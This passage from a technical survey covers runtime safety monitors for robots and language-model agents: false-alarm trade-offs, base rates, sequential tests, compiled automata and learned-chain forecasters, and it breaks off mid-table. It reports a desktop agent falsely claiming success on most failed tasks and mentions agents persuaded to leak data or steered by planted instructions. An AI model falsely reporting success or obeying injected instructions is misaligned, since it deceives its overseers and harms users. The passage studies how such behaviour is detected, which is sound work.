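Here p is the share of runs that fail and d is the share of failures that the monitor detects. With p = 0.137, the tolerable false-alarm rate was 1.0% of successful runs, but the monitor raised false alarms in 7.25%. Even for an ideal detector that identified every failure at the first step, the tolerable rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms came. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never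 raised an alarm on the test runs.

These results depend on the loss assigned to each outcome. A simulated timeout damages nothing. If each failure also broke an object worth ten resets, and the alarm came in time to prevent this, the share of alarms that must be real for the monitor to break even would fall from 93% to about 22%, and the same monitor would be well worth using. The 22% figure includes the chance that the new attempt after a false alarm also fails and breaks an object, which raises the loss from a false alarm to about 2.8 resets. Replacing the reset with a scripted manoeuvre, in which the arm lets go, backs off and tries again, reduced the extra loss by a factor of between 3 and 13, but still gave no clear improvement over ignoring the alarms. However, on a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, one monitor did reduce the total loss even with full resets.

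### When violations are rare

Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains a violation. A monitor detects 95% of these episodes and raises false alarms in 1% of safe ones. Over 100,000 episodes, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe episodes | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 8.7%, are real. Catching all 100 violations would raise the share only to 9.1%. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to less than 0.1%.

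The monitor can still be acceptable even though only 8.7% of its alarms are correct. It raises 10.5 false alarms for each violation it detects, so it is worth having if a missed violation does more than 10.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. This holds only if operators keep responding to alarms, and they may stop after finding nothing wrong ten times in a row.

Benchmarks often hide the problem because they contain far more violations than real use does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict misbehaviour before it happens, corrects for this by recalculating the share of alarms that are real as if 8% of cases were violations. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of violations and at least 70% of its alarms are real. A monitor that only just meets both conditions has a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. If one case in 1,000 were a violation instead,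 only 2.6% of its alarms would be real. The 8% is a rough substitute for the rate of misbehaviour by models, since it is the rate of malicious requests from users.

### Which figures to report

A false-alarm rate per step can make a monitor look much better than it is. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks will raise 3.6 an hour. The owner can judge how much work the monitor will create from the number of alarms, real and false, per operating hour.

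If an alarm stops the whole episode, the false alarm rate per episode matters more than the rate per call. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a monitor that flags individual calls by an AI agent that another agent may have persuaded to leak information. With a threshold that flags 5% of harmless calls, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. Independent flags would have produced a figure of about 69%, but flags tended to cluster in the same episodes. The amount of clustering is hard to guess, so engineers should choose the threshold by measuring the rate per episode.

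A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor can detect more violations just by raising more alarms. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a language model that judged an agent's actions one at a time detected 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe traces. When it could also read the recent steps, it detected 57.9% of violations but flagged 47.1% of safe traces, so the extra context led it to flag more of both without making it better at telling them apart.

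Engineers should also report how early the alarms come. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent that carries out tasks on a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks but claimed success in 64 of those failures. Their monitor adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated actions and unusually long reasoning, in a CUSUM score. They set the score's threshold for three different limits on false alarms.

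| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures detected | Median steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

The median warning gets shorter down the table, even though lowering the threshold can only make the alarm in a given run come earlier. This happens because lower thresholds also catch failures that the stricter ones missed, and they catch these late. The median therefore has to be read together with the share of failures it covers.

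An alarm raised well before a run ends is still useless if nothing can save the run by then. For one robot-arm policy, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked for the last point in each failed run at which either carrying on or the scripted manoeuvre would still succeed at least half the time. Only 34 of 66 failed runs had such a point, at a median of step 64. The monitor described above raised its alarms at step 133 on average. Standard detection scores would not show whether an alarm came in time. Every failed run lasted 220 steps, so a program that only counted steps got a perfect score for separating failures from successes once the runs had ended.

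### Errors that engineers can avoid

Some errors are unavoidable because the future is uncertain, but others come from bad inputs, needless caution or poor calibration.

An exact rule gives wrong verdicts if the labels are wrong. The robot's contact sensor misses a docked robot with probability 0.2 at each step, so the monitor for the charger rule may report a late arrival when the robot is already charging. Under the specified policy, if the robot stays docked and the sensor's errors are independent, this can happen in three ways:

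- The robot docks after one step and the sensor misses it three times, with probability 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.0072.
- It docks after two steps and the sensor misses it twice, with probability 0.09 × 0.04 = 0.0036.
- It docks after three steps and the sensor misses it once, with probability 0.009 × 0.2 = 0.0018.

The total is 0.0126 per warning, while the robot is actually late with probability 0.001. So only about 7% of the alarms are real, even though the rule is exact and the monitor applies it correctly.

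In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) study monitors whose sensor readings may be lost, duplicated, swapped with a neighbour or altered before they arrive. They ask what such a monitor must receive to be certain that a property holds of the original readings. If up to *l* readings may be corrupted, the monitor must detect an event *k* + *l* times to prove that it happened *k* times, and they prove that no weaker condition is enough.

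If one reading may be wrong, the monitor needs two *zone* readings to prove that the robot was in the restricted zone. A monitor that waits for the second reading raises no false alarms, but it misses a robot that enters for a single step. The limit *l* covers the whole trace, so if a sensor keeps making errors at a steady rate, they will eventually exceed any fixed limit.

A second channel can provide certainty without this loss. Suppose one channel may swap two neighbouring readings and another may corrupt one reading. If both report the same sequence of different places, such as hall, corridor, charger, every reading except the last must be right. A swap within the sequence would put two readings out of place, but the other channel can have only one wrong, so the two reports would differ. The last reading remains uncertain because it may have been swapped with the next one, which has not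 yet arrived.

Some rules are immune to certain kinds of noise, meaning that the noise never changes the verdict. A repeated reading cannot affect "eventually *charger*", but it can make an arrival after three steps look like an arrival after four, which would break the charger rule. A lost reading can hide a real late arrival. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) points out that a standard monitor wrongly treats a missing event as false rather than unknown.

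Monitors built on worst-case assumptions, like the cautious monitors of Skurka and colleagues, raise false alarms by design, whereas the cost formula assumes a calibrated risk. In the earlier example with the contact sensor, the monitor raised an alarm at a worst-case risk of 0.1, although the risk under the specified policy was only about 0.016. If the robot follows its policy, that alarm makes sense only for an owner who thinks a late arrival is more than 60 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold of 0.05 implies a factor of 19, so the worst-case estimate adds caution beyond what the threshold already includes.

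Thresholds also cause errors when engineers tune and test them on the same runs. Kumar and colleagues report that a threshold tuned on the recorded runs to give 10% false alarms detected 49.3% of failures, compared with 42.3% for one with a guaranteed limit on its false-alarm rate. To get the guarantee, they used separate successful runs, started with the strictest threshold and relaxed it only as long as a statistical test confirmed that the false-alarm rate was below the limit. The limit then holds with 95% confidence for new runs of the same kind.

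A false-alarm rate set on one group of runs may not hold on others. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled. One of the robot-arm monitors, tuned to 5% on validation runs, reached 26.5% on new tasks. A threshold can also become too strict. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), researchers set thresholds on neutral episodes and applied them to episodes in which agents had incentives to break rules or were under pressure to do so. One language model's warnings were all correct, but it caught only 1% of the violations, while the best method caught 81%.

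### E-valuator: from scores to a test

Many AI agents come with a verifier, a second model that scores the agent's apparent chance of success at each step. Stopping every run whose score falls below 0.1 does not limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, even if the scores are calibrated. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a verifier assigns a success probability of 0.005 to 99% of runs and 0.5 to the rest, and both probabilities are correct. If it flags every score up to 0.01, 99.5% of its alarms are real, but it also flags about half of all successful runs because so many runs have the low score.

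Their method turns the scores into a sequential test of the hypothesis that the run will succeed:

1. Collect finished runs, with the verifier's score at each step and a label for whether the final answer was right. Split them at random into two halves.
2. On one half, train a simple classifier for each step that estimates the probability of success, g, from the scores so far. With π as the overall share of successful runs, the evidence of failure is the likelihood ratio M = (1 − g)/g · π/(1 − π).
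3. On the other half, take only the successful runs and record the highest M that each one reached at any step.
4. Choose a threshold from these maxima so that, with high confidence, at most the permitted share of new successful runs will ever exceed it.
5. In a new run, raise an alarm when M exceeds the threshold.

Using the highest value in each run makes this a limit per run instead of per step. If the true likelihood ratio were known, Ville's inequality would give a threshold without steps 3 and 4, but an estimated ratio may not satisfy the inequality. To keep the overall rate within 10%, Sadhuka and colleagues aim for 9% and allow a 1% chance that the threshold is too low. Step 3 then needs at least 49 successful runs. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

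E-valuator was tested with three agents on six sets of questions. GSM8k, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems, while HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro test knowledge and reasoning. E-valuator stayed within the limit on all six. These are the results for HotpotQA with a limit of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, with the limit itself as threshold | 60% | 16% |
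| Estimated likelihood ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 16% |
| Verifier's score, threshold from steps 3 and 4 | 12% | 64% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 22% |

Of the two methods that kept to the false-alarm limit, E-valuator missed fewer failures, but it flagged nearly a third of the successful runs to do so. A stricter limit would mean more missed failures. The main obstacle is the verifiers, which in these tests scored a successful run above a failed one only 59% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

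Stopping flagged runs early saves computation but loses some correct answers. On MATH, the agent used 84% of its usual tokens (units of text), and its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as much and reduced accuracy to about 48%, so the gain over random skipping was small at this setting. On the most favourable dataset, the agent kept 90% of its accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

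E-valuator's guarantee covers only false alarms. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows more generally that a monitor with a bounded false-alarm rate can still allow some violations above the permitted rate before it raises an alarm. Engineers who worry more about missed failures can swap E-valuator's two hypotheses. It then limits the share of failed runs it misses but no longer limits false alarms.

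## What does a monitor cost to run, and how can the cost be cut?

A monitor with acceptable error rates can still be too slow or use too many resources to be practical. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) defines a monitor's overhead as the extra running time it causes, divided by the program's running time without it. *Selective Monitoring* (Grigore and Kiefer, 2018) says that developers usually turn runtime verification off in finished software because the overhead is prohibitive. *An In-depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing* (2024), which covers 1,571 open-source projects, describes overhead as a widely perceived obstacle even during testing.

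### Where the cost arises

At each step, the delivery robot's monitor reads the robot's position and battery, sends the readings to the computer it runs on, updates its verdict and stores what it needs for the next update. Reading and sending take about the same amount of work however long the run has lasted. Reading can take the most work for a robot with cameras, because the robot first has to determine from the images where everything is.

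The time and memory needed for updates and storage depend on the method. A compiled automaton stores only its current state, and an e-process against a fixed alternative stores one number. A filter for a Markov chain stores one probability per state, but if these are exact fractions, they gain digits with every observation. Unrolling must store the whole trace. On Junges and colleagues' Evade I model, the unrolled model averaged 332 states after 100 observations and 1,655 after 500, and the average update time rose from 0.01 to 0.08 seconds.

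| Method | Time per step |
|---|---|
| Compiled automaton | one table lookup |
| Test of the robot's choices | one multiplication |
| Regression from traces to risks | 0.003 ms |
| Learned barrier certificate | 0.43 ms, without reading the state |
| Conformal monitor | 1.6 ms, on a graphics processor |
| Learned HMM | 1.8 ms |
| Learned interval HMM | 20 ms |
| Filtering in an MDP, keeping only corner beliefs | 10 to 60 ms on average, if it met the one-second limit |
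| Unrolling an MDP, exact solver | under 5 to 140 ms on average, if it met the same limit |

These figures come from different machines and models, so only large differences are meaningful. Whether an update time is acceptable depends on how often events arrive. If the robot makes one decision per second, an update of 20 milliseconds uses 2% of the available time. At the same 20 milliseconds per update, a file system that produces 10,000 events per second would need 200 seconds of computing for every second of operation.

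### Compiling the monitor in advance

The five-state machine for the charger rule takes little computation to run because engineers do all the reasoning before deployment, but it relies on the labels being clearly observable. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) describes how to compile monitors for systems with a hidden state. These monitors are also finite automata, and they raise an alarm when the trace risk is too high without computing a belief while the system runs.

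Their example is a car that can be on a dry road, on an icy patch or off the road. Its sensor recognises a dry road but reports "icy" in both of the other cases. From a dry road, the car moves onto ice with probability 9/10 and leaves the road with probability 1/10. From ice, it returns to a dry road with probability 1/2, stays on ice with probability 1/4 and leaves the road with probability 1/4. Once off the road, it stays there. Three paths fit the trace dry, icy, icy:

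- dry, ice, ice, with probability 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40
- dry, ice, off the road, with probability 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40
- dry, off the road, off the road, with probability 1/10 = 4/40

The last two paths end off the road, so the trace risk is 13/22, or about 0.59.

A "dry" reading proves that the car is on the road, so the risk depends only on the number of icy readings since the last dry one. It is 0.10 after one, 0.59 after two and 0.87 after three. With an alarm threshold of 0.25, the automaton therefore needs only three states, for zero, one, and two or more icy readings. It raises an alarm in the third state.

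van der Maas and Junges allow separate safe and unsafe thresholds. A correct monitor must raise an alarm on every trace with a risk above the unsafe threshold and on no trace with a risk below the safe one. Between the two, either answer is acceptable. If the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.25, the monitor may do as it likes after a single icy reading. An automaton with only two states, which raises an alarm at every icy reading, is then also correct. It needs less memory, but the driver gets alarms at a risk of 0.10.

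To prove that an automaton misses no alarms, one has to consider every trace up to a chosen length, called the horizon. The number of traces can grow exponentially with the horizon, so van der Maas and Junges do not test them one at a time. They turn the search for a missed alarm into policy synthesis, the search for a policy that meets a requirement:

1. Pair the states of the HMM with those of the automaton, so that each path also records whether the monitor is silent.
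2. Make a separate copy of these pairs for every step up to the horizon. From a final state where the monitor is silent, the system goes to a goal with a probability equal to that state's risk, scaled to at most 1, and otherwise to a safe end. From a final state with an alarm, it goes back to the start.
3. Let a policy choose the next observation at every step. If the system produces a different one, send it back to the start, as in the unrolling method.
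4. Require the policy to make the same choice in all states that belong to the same step. The choices then cannot depend on the hidden state, so they spell out a single trace.
5. Search for a policy of this kind that reaches the goal with a probability above the threshold.

This policy is used only in the calculation and is separate from the policy that drives the car. If the search finds such a policy, its choices give a trace on which the monitor misses an alarm. If no such policy exists, the monitor misses no alarms within the horizon.

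Suppose an automaton raises an alarm only after three icy readings. After the first dry reading, the policy that chooses "icy" twice reaches the goal in a single attempt with probability 13/40, reaches the safe end with probability 9/40 and returns to the start with probability 18/40. Since it tries again after each return, it eventually reaches the goal with probability 13/22, and this probability reveals the missed alarm. A similar construction finds false alarms.

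Computing the risk of a given trace is easy, but finding the riskiest trace is hard. Deciding whether a monitor is correct is coNP-complete. An error is a single trace, so one can confirm it quickly by running that trace through the automaton and computing its risk, but no known method finds errors quickly in every case.

The proof of hardness encodes a logical formula as an HMM. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not y", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The HMM picks a clause at random, and the trace gives each variable a value. The system ends in a dangerous state if those values satisfy the picked clause. The trace does not show which clause was picked, so its risk equals the share of clauses that the values satisfy. A trace with risk 1 therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Even a close approximation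 of the highest risk is hard to compute.

van der Maas and Junges also use the check to build the automaton. They rely on L*, a standard algorithm that learns automata from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether one particular trace should raise an alarm, and a program answers it by computing the trace risk. Once L* has enough answers, it proposes an automaton. An equivalence query then asks whether the proposal is correct. The check either confirms this or returns a trace on which the automaton is wrong, and L* uses that trace to improve it. Early proposals contain many errors, so the program first tries up to 200 random traces and runs the full check only if they reveal nothing.

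Van der Maas and Junges also built a baseline that uses up to 100,000 random traces instead of the full check. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the baseline's monitor missed alarms, but none of its monitors raised false alarms. The verified automata had up to hundreds of states and tens of thousands of transitions, and most were at least 1.5 times smaller than the baseline's. Accepting either answer for risks between 0.1 and 0.35 made the verified automata another two to five times smaller. Neither way of learning was clearly faster.

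The largest proof took about 6 seconds and covers a refuelling robot with 132 states and 72 possible observations, over a horizon of 10 steps. Van der Maas and Junges put the number of traces at 10²², which looks too high, because 72 observations allow only about 4 × 10¹⁸ sequences of up to ten. Either way, there are too many traces to check one by one. Other proofs took much longer, and one for a model with 397 states took 82 minutes.

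The horizon limits the method more than the size of the model does. For a version of the icy road with only three states, one check took at most a second with a horizon of 10 and about 21 minutes with a horizon of 25. A robot that makes one decision per second would pass a horizon of 25 in under half a minute. Beyond the horizon, the membership queries treat every trace as safe, so the automaton may miss a danger that it would have reported earlier. Engineers can restart the monitor whenever an observation identifies the state, as a dry reading does, because earlier observations then no longer matter, but many systems never produce such an observation.

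The method also requires a known HMM, so engineers must fix the policy before they compile the monitor. If they learn the HMM from data, the proof covers only the learned model, which may contain errors. Skurka and colleagues found that an ordinary learned HMM can assign a low risk to rare but dangerous traces, and a monitor compiled from it would make the same mistake. The membership queries also treat traces that are impossible in the model as safe. If the model omits the possibility that a door sticks, the compiled monitor may therefore give no warning when one does. A belief filter would at least show that no state fits the observations.

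### Skipping observations

After compilation, each update takes little computation, but the monitor still reads every observation. Grigore and Kiefer ask how many observations it can skip without losing any verdicts. Their system is a known Markov chain that emits an output at every step, and an automaton defines which runs are faulty. Before each step, the monitor decides whether to observe the next output. They look for the plan that minimizes the expected number of observations while still reaching a verdict on as many runs as a monitor that observes every output.

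Suppose the delivery robot starts at the depot, crosses the hall at step 1, is in either the permitted lift or the restricted zone at step 2, and stays at the charger from step 3 onwards. A monitor that observes every step needs two observations to tell whether the robot entered the zone. It can skip the first, because the robot always crosses the hall, and observe only step 2. If it skipped step 2 as well, it would observe only the charger from then on and could never tell whether the robot had entered the zone.

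In this example, each output identifies the robot's state. Grigore and Kiefer prove that in all such chains the best plan is to postpone each observation for as long as possible. Before the system runs, a program computes how long that is by searching for two possible histories that could produce the same next output but require different verdicts. The monitor must make an observation before a skip could make two such histories indistinguishable. The program runs in polynomial time, and its plan depends on which transitions are possible but not on their exact probabilities.

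If outputs do not identify the state, no program can determine, for every chain, whether some observation plan reaches a verdict on every run with fewer than three observations on average. The problem remains undecidable even for chains where a monitor that observes every output would reach a verdict with probability 1.

The saving can cause a delay. Suppose that the robot parks for good either in a permitted bay or in the zone, but at each step it first stays in the hall with probability 1/3. A monitor that looks at every step needs 1.5 observations on average. If it skips three steps before each look, it needs only

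1 / (1 − (1/3)⁴) = 1.0125

If a robot goes straight into the zone, the monitor then reports it three steps late. Longer waits bring the average even closer to 1. Grigore and Kiefer count observations but not time, so waiting longer is always better in their theory. An engineer who needs prompt alarms has to limit the wait.

The theory also works poorly for rules that a policy is bound to break eventually. If the warnings never stop, even a robot that follows its specified policy will be late at some point with probability 1. Under Grigore and Kiefer's definition, a monitor can therefore classify the run as faulty before observing anything. That verdict is correct, but the owner cannot learn from it when the robot is late.

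Grigore and Kiefer tested their method on 11 widely copied Java projects, using the rule that a program must not call *next* twice on a list without calling *hasNext* in between. In more than 90% of cases, analysis of the code determined in advance whether the program obeyed the rule, so no monitoring was necessary. In the remaining cases, the best plan needed about half as many observations as a monitor that observes every step until it reaches a verdict. The median ratio ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across the projects, and individual monitors varied widely. These are expected values, computed for chains with randomly drawn probabilities. Grigore and Kiefer did not measure how much faster the programs ran.

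A monitor can also save bandwidth by querying only some of its sensors. *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (2025) describes a monitor that requests individual readings and can prioritize the important ones. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) describes one that chooses queries to reduce uncertainty about the next *k* steps, whereas most earlier work tried to improve the estimate of the current state. The delivery robot's monitor could check the contact sensor often while a deadline is open and rarely at other times.

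Skipping observations makes it harder to detect a change of policy. If the robot's probability of carrying on rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the same transitions remain possible, so the plan still reaches a verdict on every run. But the test for a policy change uses the robot's choices as data, and a monitor that observes only at each deadline misses most of them.

### Sampling events and filling the gaps

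Grigore and Kiefer look for the lowest monitoring overhead possible without losing certainty. Stoller and colleagues instead set a fixed limit on overhead. When monitoring is about to exceed that limit, the program temporarily stops reporting events, and the monitor estimates what happened in the gaps.

The estimate comes from an HMM learned from complete traces. The monitor keeps a probability for each pair of an HMM state and a state of the rule's automaton. It updates these probabilities by forward filtering when it receives an event. During a gap, it advances them through the HMM, averaging over all the events that could have occurred. If the number of missed events is unknown, it also averages over the possible lengths of the gap.

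Suppose the low-battery warning comes on, and the delivery robot's monitor misses the next three steps, then observes the robot at the charger on the fourth. The robot had a probability of 0.999 of arriving in time and 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 of arriving one step late, so the probability that it was late, given that it has reached the charger, is 0.0009 / 0.9999, or about 0.09%. A monitor that ignores the gap would treat the warning and the arrival as successive steps and report that the robot was on time.

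Stoller and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of commands sent to a Mars rover. The rule required each command to succeed eventually, without failing first. They produced 200 traces averaging 587 events and used half to learn the model and half to test it. About half of the traces broke the rule. A simulated overhead controller removed 47% of the events. They then grouped the traces by estimated probability of compliance and compared each group's average estimate with the share of its traces that complied. The average difference was 0.02, versus 0.31 for a method that ignored the gaps.

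The test was easier than monitoring in practice because Stoller and colleagues used the complete traces, which a real monitor would not have, to work out which command each missing event belonged to. The monitor also gives a probability instead of a definite verdict, so individual verdicts remain uncertain even when the average error is small.

The HMM also fills each gap with the behaviour it learned in training. If the robot has drifted and now carries on with probability 0.3, the probability that it was late in the example above is 0.0189 / 0.9919, or 1.9%. The monitor still reports 0.09%, about a twentieth of the true value. It therefore misses a change of policy during a gap unless the events around the gap reveal it.

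Filling gaps also takes computing time. For an HMM with N states, an ordinary update takes on the order of N² operations, and the automaton and the gaps add to this. If these calculations come out of the same budget, the monitor has to skip more events, creating more gaps. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues avoid this in *Adaptive Runtime Verification* (2012) by computing the beliefs in advance. They start from the initial belief, compute the next belief for every possible observation, and repeat this for each new belief. This gives a graph whose nodes are beliefs and whose arrows are observations. At runtime the monitor only follows one arrow per observation, which takes constant time.

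The graph could be infinite, so the program merges beliefs that differ by no more than a chosen amount ε. Using ε = 0.1 and a model with three HMM states and four automaton states, Bartocci and colleagues got graphs with between 11,622 and 33,234 nodes. They argue that each merger adds at most ε to the error and that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 does not enlarge it. The second claim is wrong in general because rescaling after an improbable observation can turn a tiny error into a very large one, as the runway example showed. A monitor that uses such a graph is fast, but its error has no useful limit after such an observation.

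Bartocci and colleagues also decide how to divide the monitoring budget among objects. For each state, a model checker computes in advance the expected number of steps before a violation, and the program stores these numbers in a table. Objects with a shorter expected time get more monitoring. This measure can mislead, because an object with a 50% chance of a violation at the next step and a 50% chance of never having one has an infinite expected time and so gets the lowest priority.

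The system was tested on Btrfs, a Linux file system, for violations of the rule that a program may use certain shared data only while it holds a lock. The monitor covered a random share of function calls. In two of the three configurations, the processor's debugging hardware also watched one object per thread continuously, chosen either at random or by its expected time to a violation. The table gives the percentage of inserted errors that the monitor detected, and the average number of monitored objects that it wrongly classified as faulty at the end of an error-free run.

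| Calls monitored | Detected, no hardware | Detected, random object | Detected, riskiest object | False alarms, no hardware | False alarms, random object | False alarms, riskiest object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.0% | 57.4% | 50.1% | 30.3 | 11.7 | 12 |
| 75% | 31.2% | 69.3% | 79.4% | 47 | 36 | 17 |
| 85% | 34.1% | 72.3% | 85.1% | 5,502 | 5,606 | 5,449 |

Monitoring one object continuously improved detection far more than enlarging the random sample. Choosing the riskiest object improved it further when the monitor covered 75% or 85% of calls, but not at 50%. False alarms jumped at 85%, which is strange because more data should improve the estimates. Bartocci and colleagues were still investigating the jump when they published, so engineers cannot assume that monitoring more calls makes this kind of monitor better.

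In *Runtime Verification with Particle Filtering*, Kalajdzic, Bartocci and colleagues represent the belief by a set of random samples, called particles. More particles make the estimate more accurate but take longer to update. The monitor can also check part of the program's state with little overhead, which narrows down what may have happened during a gap in its observations.

Some systems can recover missing events from a neighbour. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) describes a robot on Mars that is due to receive a message every 30 minutes. If one does not arrive while the robot is acting on its own, the missing message was a routine signal with probability 0.9 and an order to stop with probability 0.03. If the message went to several robots, the robot can ask those nearby what they received. This reduces the uncertainty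 but adds messages, so it lowers the total overhead only where local communication uses few resources.

### Looking up risks computed in advance

Each state's risk does not depend on the trace, so a model checker can compute these risks before deployment and store them in a table. At runtime, the monitor only has to estimate the current state. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) uses this design for a simulated water tank. The model checker PRISM computes the probabilities of staying safe, and a state estimator runs alongside the system.

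The monitor can look up the risk of a single estimated state or average the risk over a distribution of states. A single lookup is faster but can miss a danger. In the runway example, the most likely state was harmless, but the average risk was still too high for a landing. The water-tank paper examines both options. Its proof that the safety estimates are conservative assumes a calibrated estimator, so a fast lookup does not make up for a poor state estimate.

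The table needs one entry per state, which limits how much detail the model can contain. A model with 10,000 map squares, 100 battery levels and four deadline stages needs 4 million entries, or about 16 megabytes at four bytes each. If the risk also depends on a second robot's position, the table grows to 160 gigabytes. Engineers then have to merge similar states and, to avoid underestimating the risk, give each group the highest risk of any state in it.

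The entries also go out of date when the policy or the surroundings change. These are the probabilities that the delivery robot will be late in three versions of the model.

| Steps left before the deadline | Specified policy | Drifted policy | Specified policy, sticking door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Two | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.078 |
| One | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.28 |

Engineers can store all three columns and switch between them when a statistical test detects a change. The test of the robot's choices needs about 22 warnings to detect the drifted policy, and until then the monitor uses risks that are too low. The monitor can avoid this delay by using the highest entry in each row from the start. But with a risk limit of 0.05, the alarm then goes off after one decision to carry on instead of two. Under the specified policy, that happens after one warning in ten instead of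 one in a hundred.

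## Do these methods work for agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to read a file, run a command or send an email. Each tool's output is added to the model's context, the text the model reads before choosing its next call. Such an agent fits the definition of an MDP policy. Each tool call is an action, which the model samples from a probability distribution, and the state is everything that affects what happens next, including the files, the accounts and the context.

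A monitor usually tracks much less than that. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) tracks only what the security rules need, such as which files contain confidential data. Before a tool call runs, the monitor works out the state the call would lead to and blocks the call if the rules forbid that state. The labels are facts such as "this file is confidential" or "the user has consented". Unlike the delivery robot's labels, which come from sensors, an agent's labels often have to be extracted from text, sometimes by another language model.

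### What a short description of the state leaves out

If the state includes the whole context, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, as the Markov property requires. But the context grows with every call, so the agent never visits the same state twice and nobody can estimate transition probabilities by counting. Engineers therefore group contexts by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates, so ten predicates give at most 1,024 states.

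This grouping can destroy the Markov property. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Its three predicates record whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. Suppose the agent, once outside, returns with probability 0.2 each minute. As it leaves, the probability that it will stay away too long is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. After nine minutes away, it is 0.8. But the predicates have the same values in the first minute as in the ninth, so a chain learned from any number of runs gives a risk of about 0.11 throughout. A monitor that warns at a risk of 0.3 would therefore give no warning before the agent broke the rule.

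Engineers can repair this example by adding a countdown to the state, as in the machine for the charger rule, because they know that time matters here. With a language model, the missing information may be one sentence that the agent read an hour ago, such as a planted instruction to ignore the stove. An agent that has read that sentence can have the same predicate values as one that has not. The robot arm's barrier certificate could use 134 exact measurements as its state, but nobody has such a list for an agent that handles email.

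Error bounds for a learned Markov chain assume that each state has fixed transition probabilities. If the probabilities depend on the run's history, the estimates converge to an average over the recorded histories, and the bound does not cover the risk of the current run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee excludes errors caused by a poor choice of predicates.

Some methods do not need a small state. An exact temporal monitor uses no probabilities, and E-valuator assumes only that new runs resemble the recorded ones. The running test of a policy needs the probability of each action given the whole history, which a language model can compute from its context. Engineers could use that test to check whether a provider has replaced the approved model, if they can still run the approved one. The test would also react to harmless changes, such as a new way of wording the same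 search.

### ProbGuard: forecasting a violation from a learned chain

ProbGuard estimates the probability that a run will stay safe from its current state onwards. It works as follows:

1. Take the predicates from the safety rule, and exclude impossible states and transitions. For example, a car that has crashed cannot go on to reach its destination.
2. Record runs of the agent, translate them into sequences of abstract states, and count the transitions.
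3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts.
4. Use the model checker PRISM to compute, for each state, the probability of never reaching an unsafe one.
5. During a new run, intervene if this probability is below a threshold θ. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

In step 3, ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every possible transition. If the data contain n visits to a state with k possible successors, and c of these visits lead to a particular successor, the estimate is

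(c + 1) / (n + k)

With 30 visits and three possible successors, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33 instead of 0. This avoids the error in the runway model, where rare events missing from the data seemed impossible.

A bound from earlier work determines how much data the chain needs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one if every state has at least this many visits:

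(1.1 · B)² · (2 / ε²) · ln(2|S| / δ) · [1/4 − (m − 2ε/3)²]

Here |S| is the number of states, and m is the largest distance between 1/2 and any estimated transition probability from the given state. B measures how strongly small errors in the transition probabilities can affect the final answer. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, eight states and B = 1, about 350 visits to each state are always enough.

In the household chains, B ranged from 1 to 481, and Wang and colleagues calculated that they needed 530 to 100,000 runs. The upper figure looks too low, because with B = 481 the formula requires more than 15 million visits to each state. For a self-driving car, B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, because the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps. For the car, they used plain frequencies, which again give probability 0 to transitions missing from the data, and a weaker guarantee that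 needs 185 to 1,016 runs. The experiments used only 30 runs for each task or driving scenario, so none of the tested monitors has the guarantee, even if its predicates are good.

The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, on tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. When the predicted probability of staying safe fell below θ, ProbGuard halted the run or added a warning to the model's prompt.

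| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
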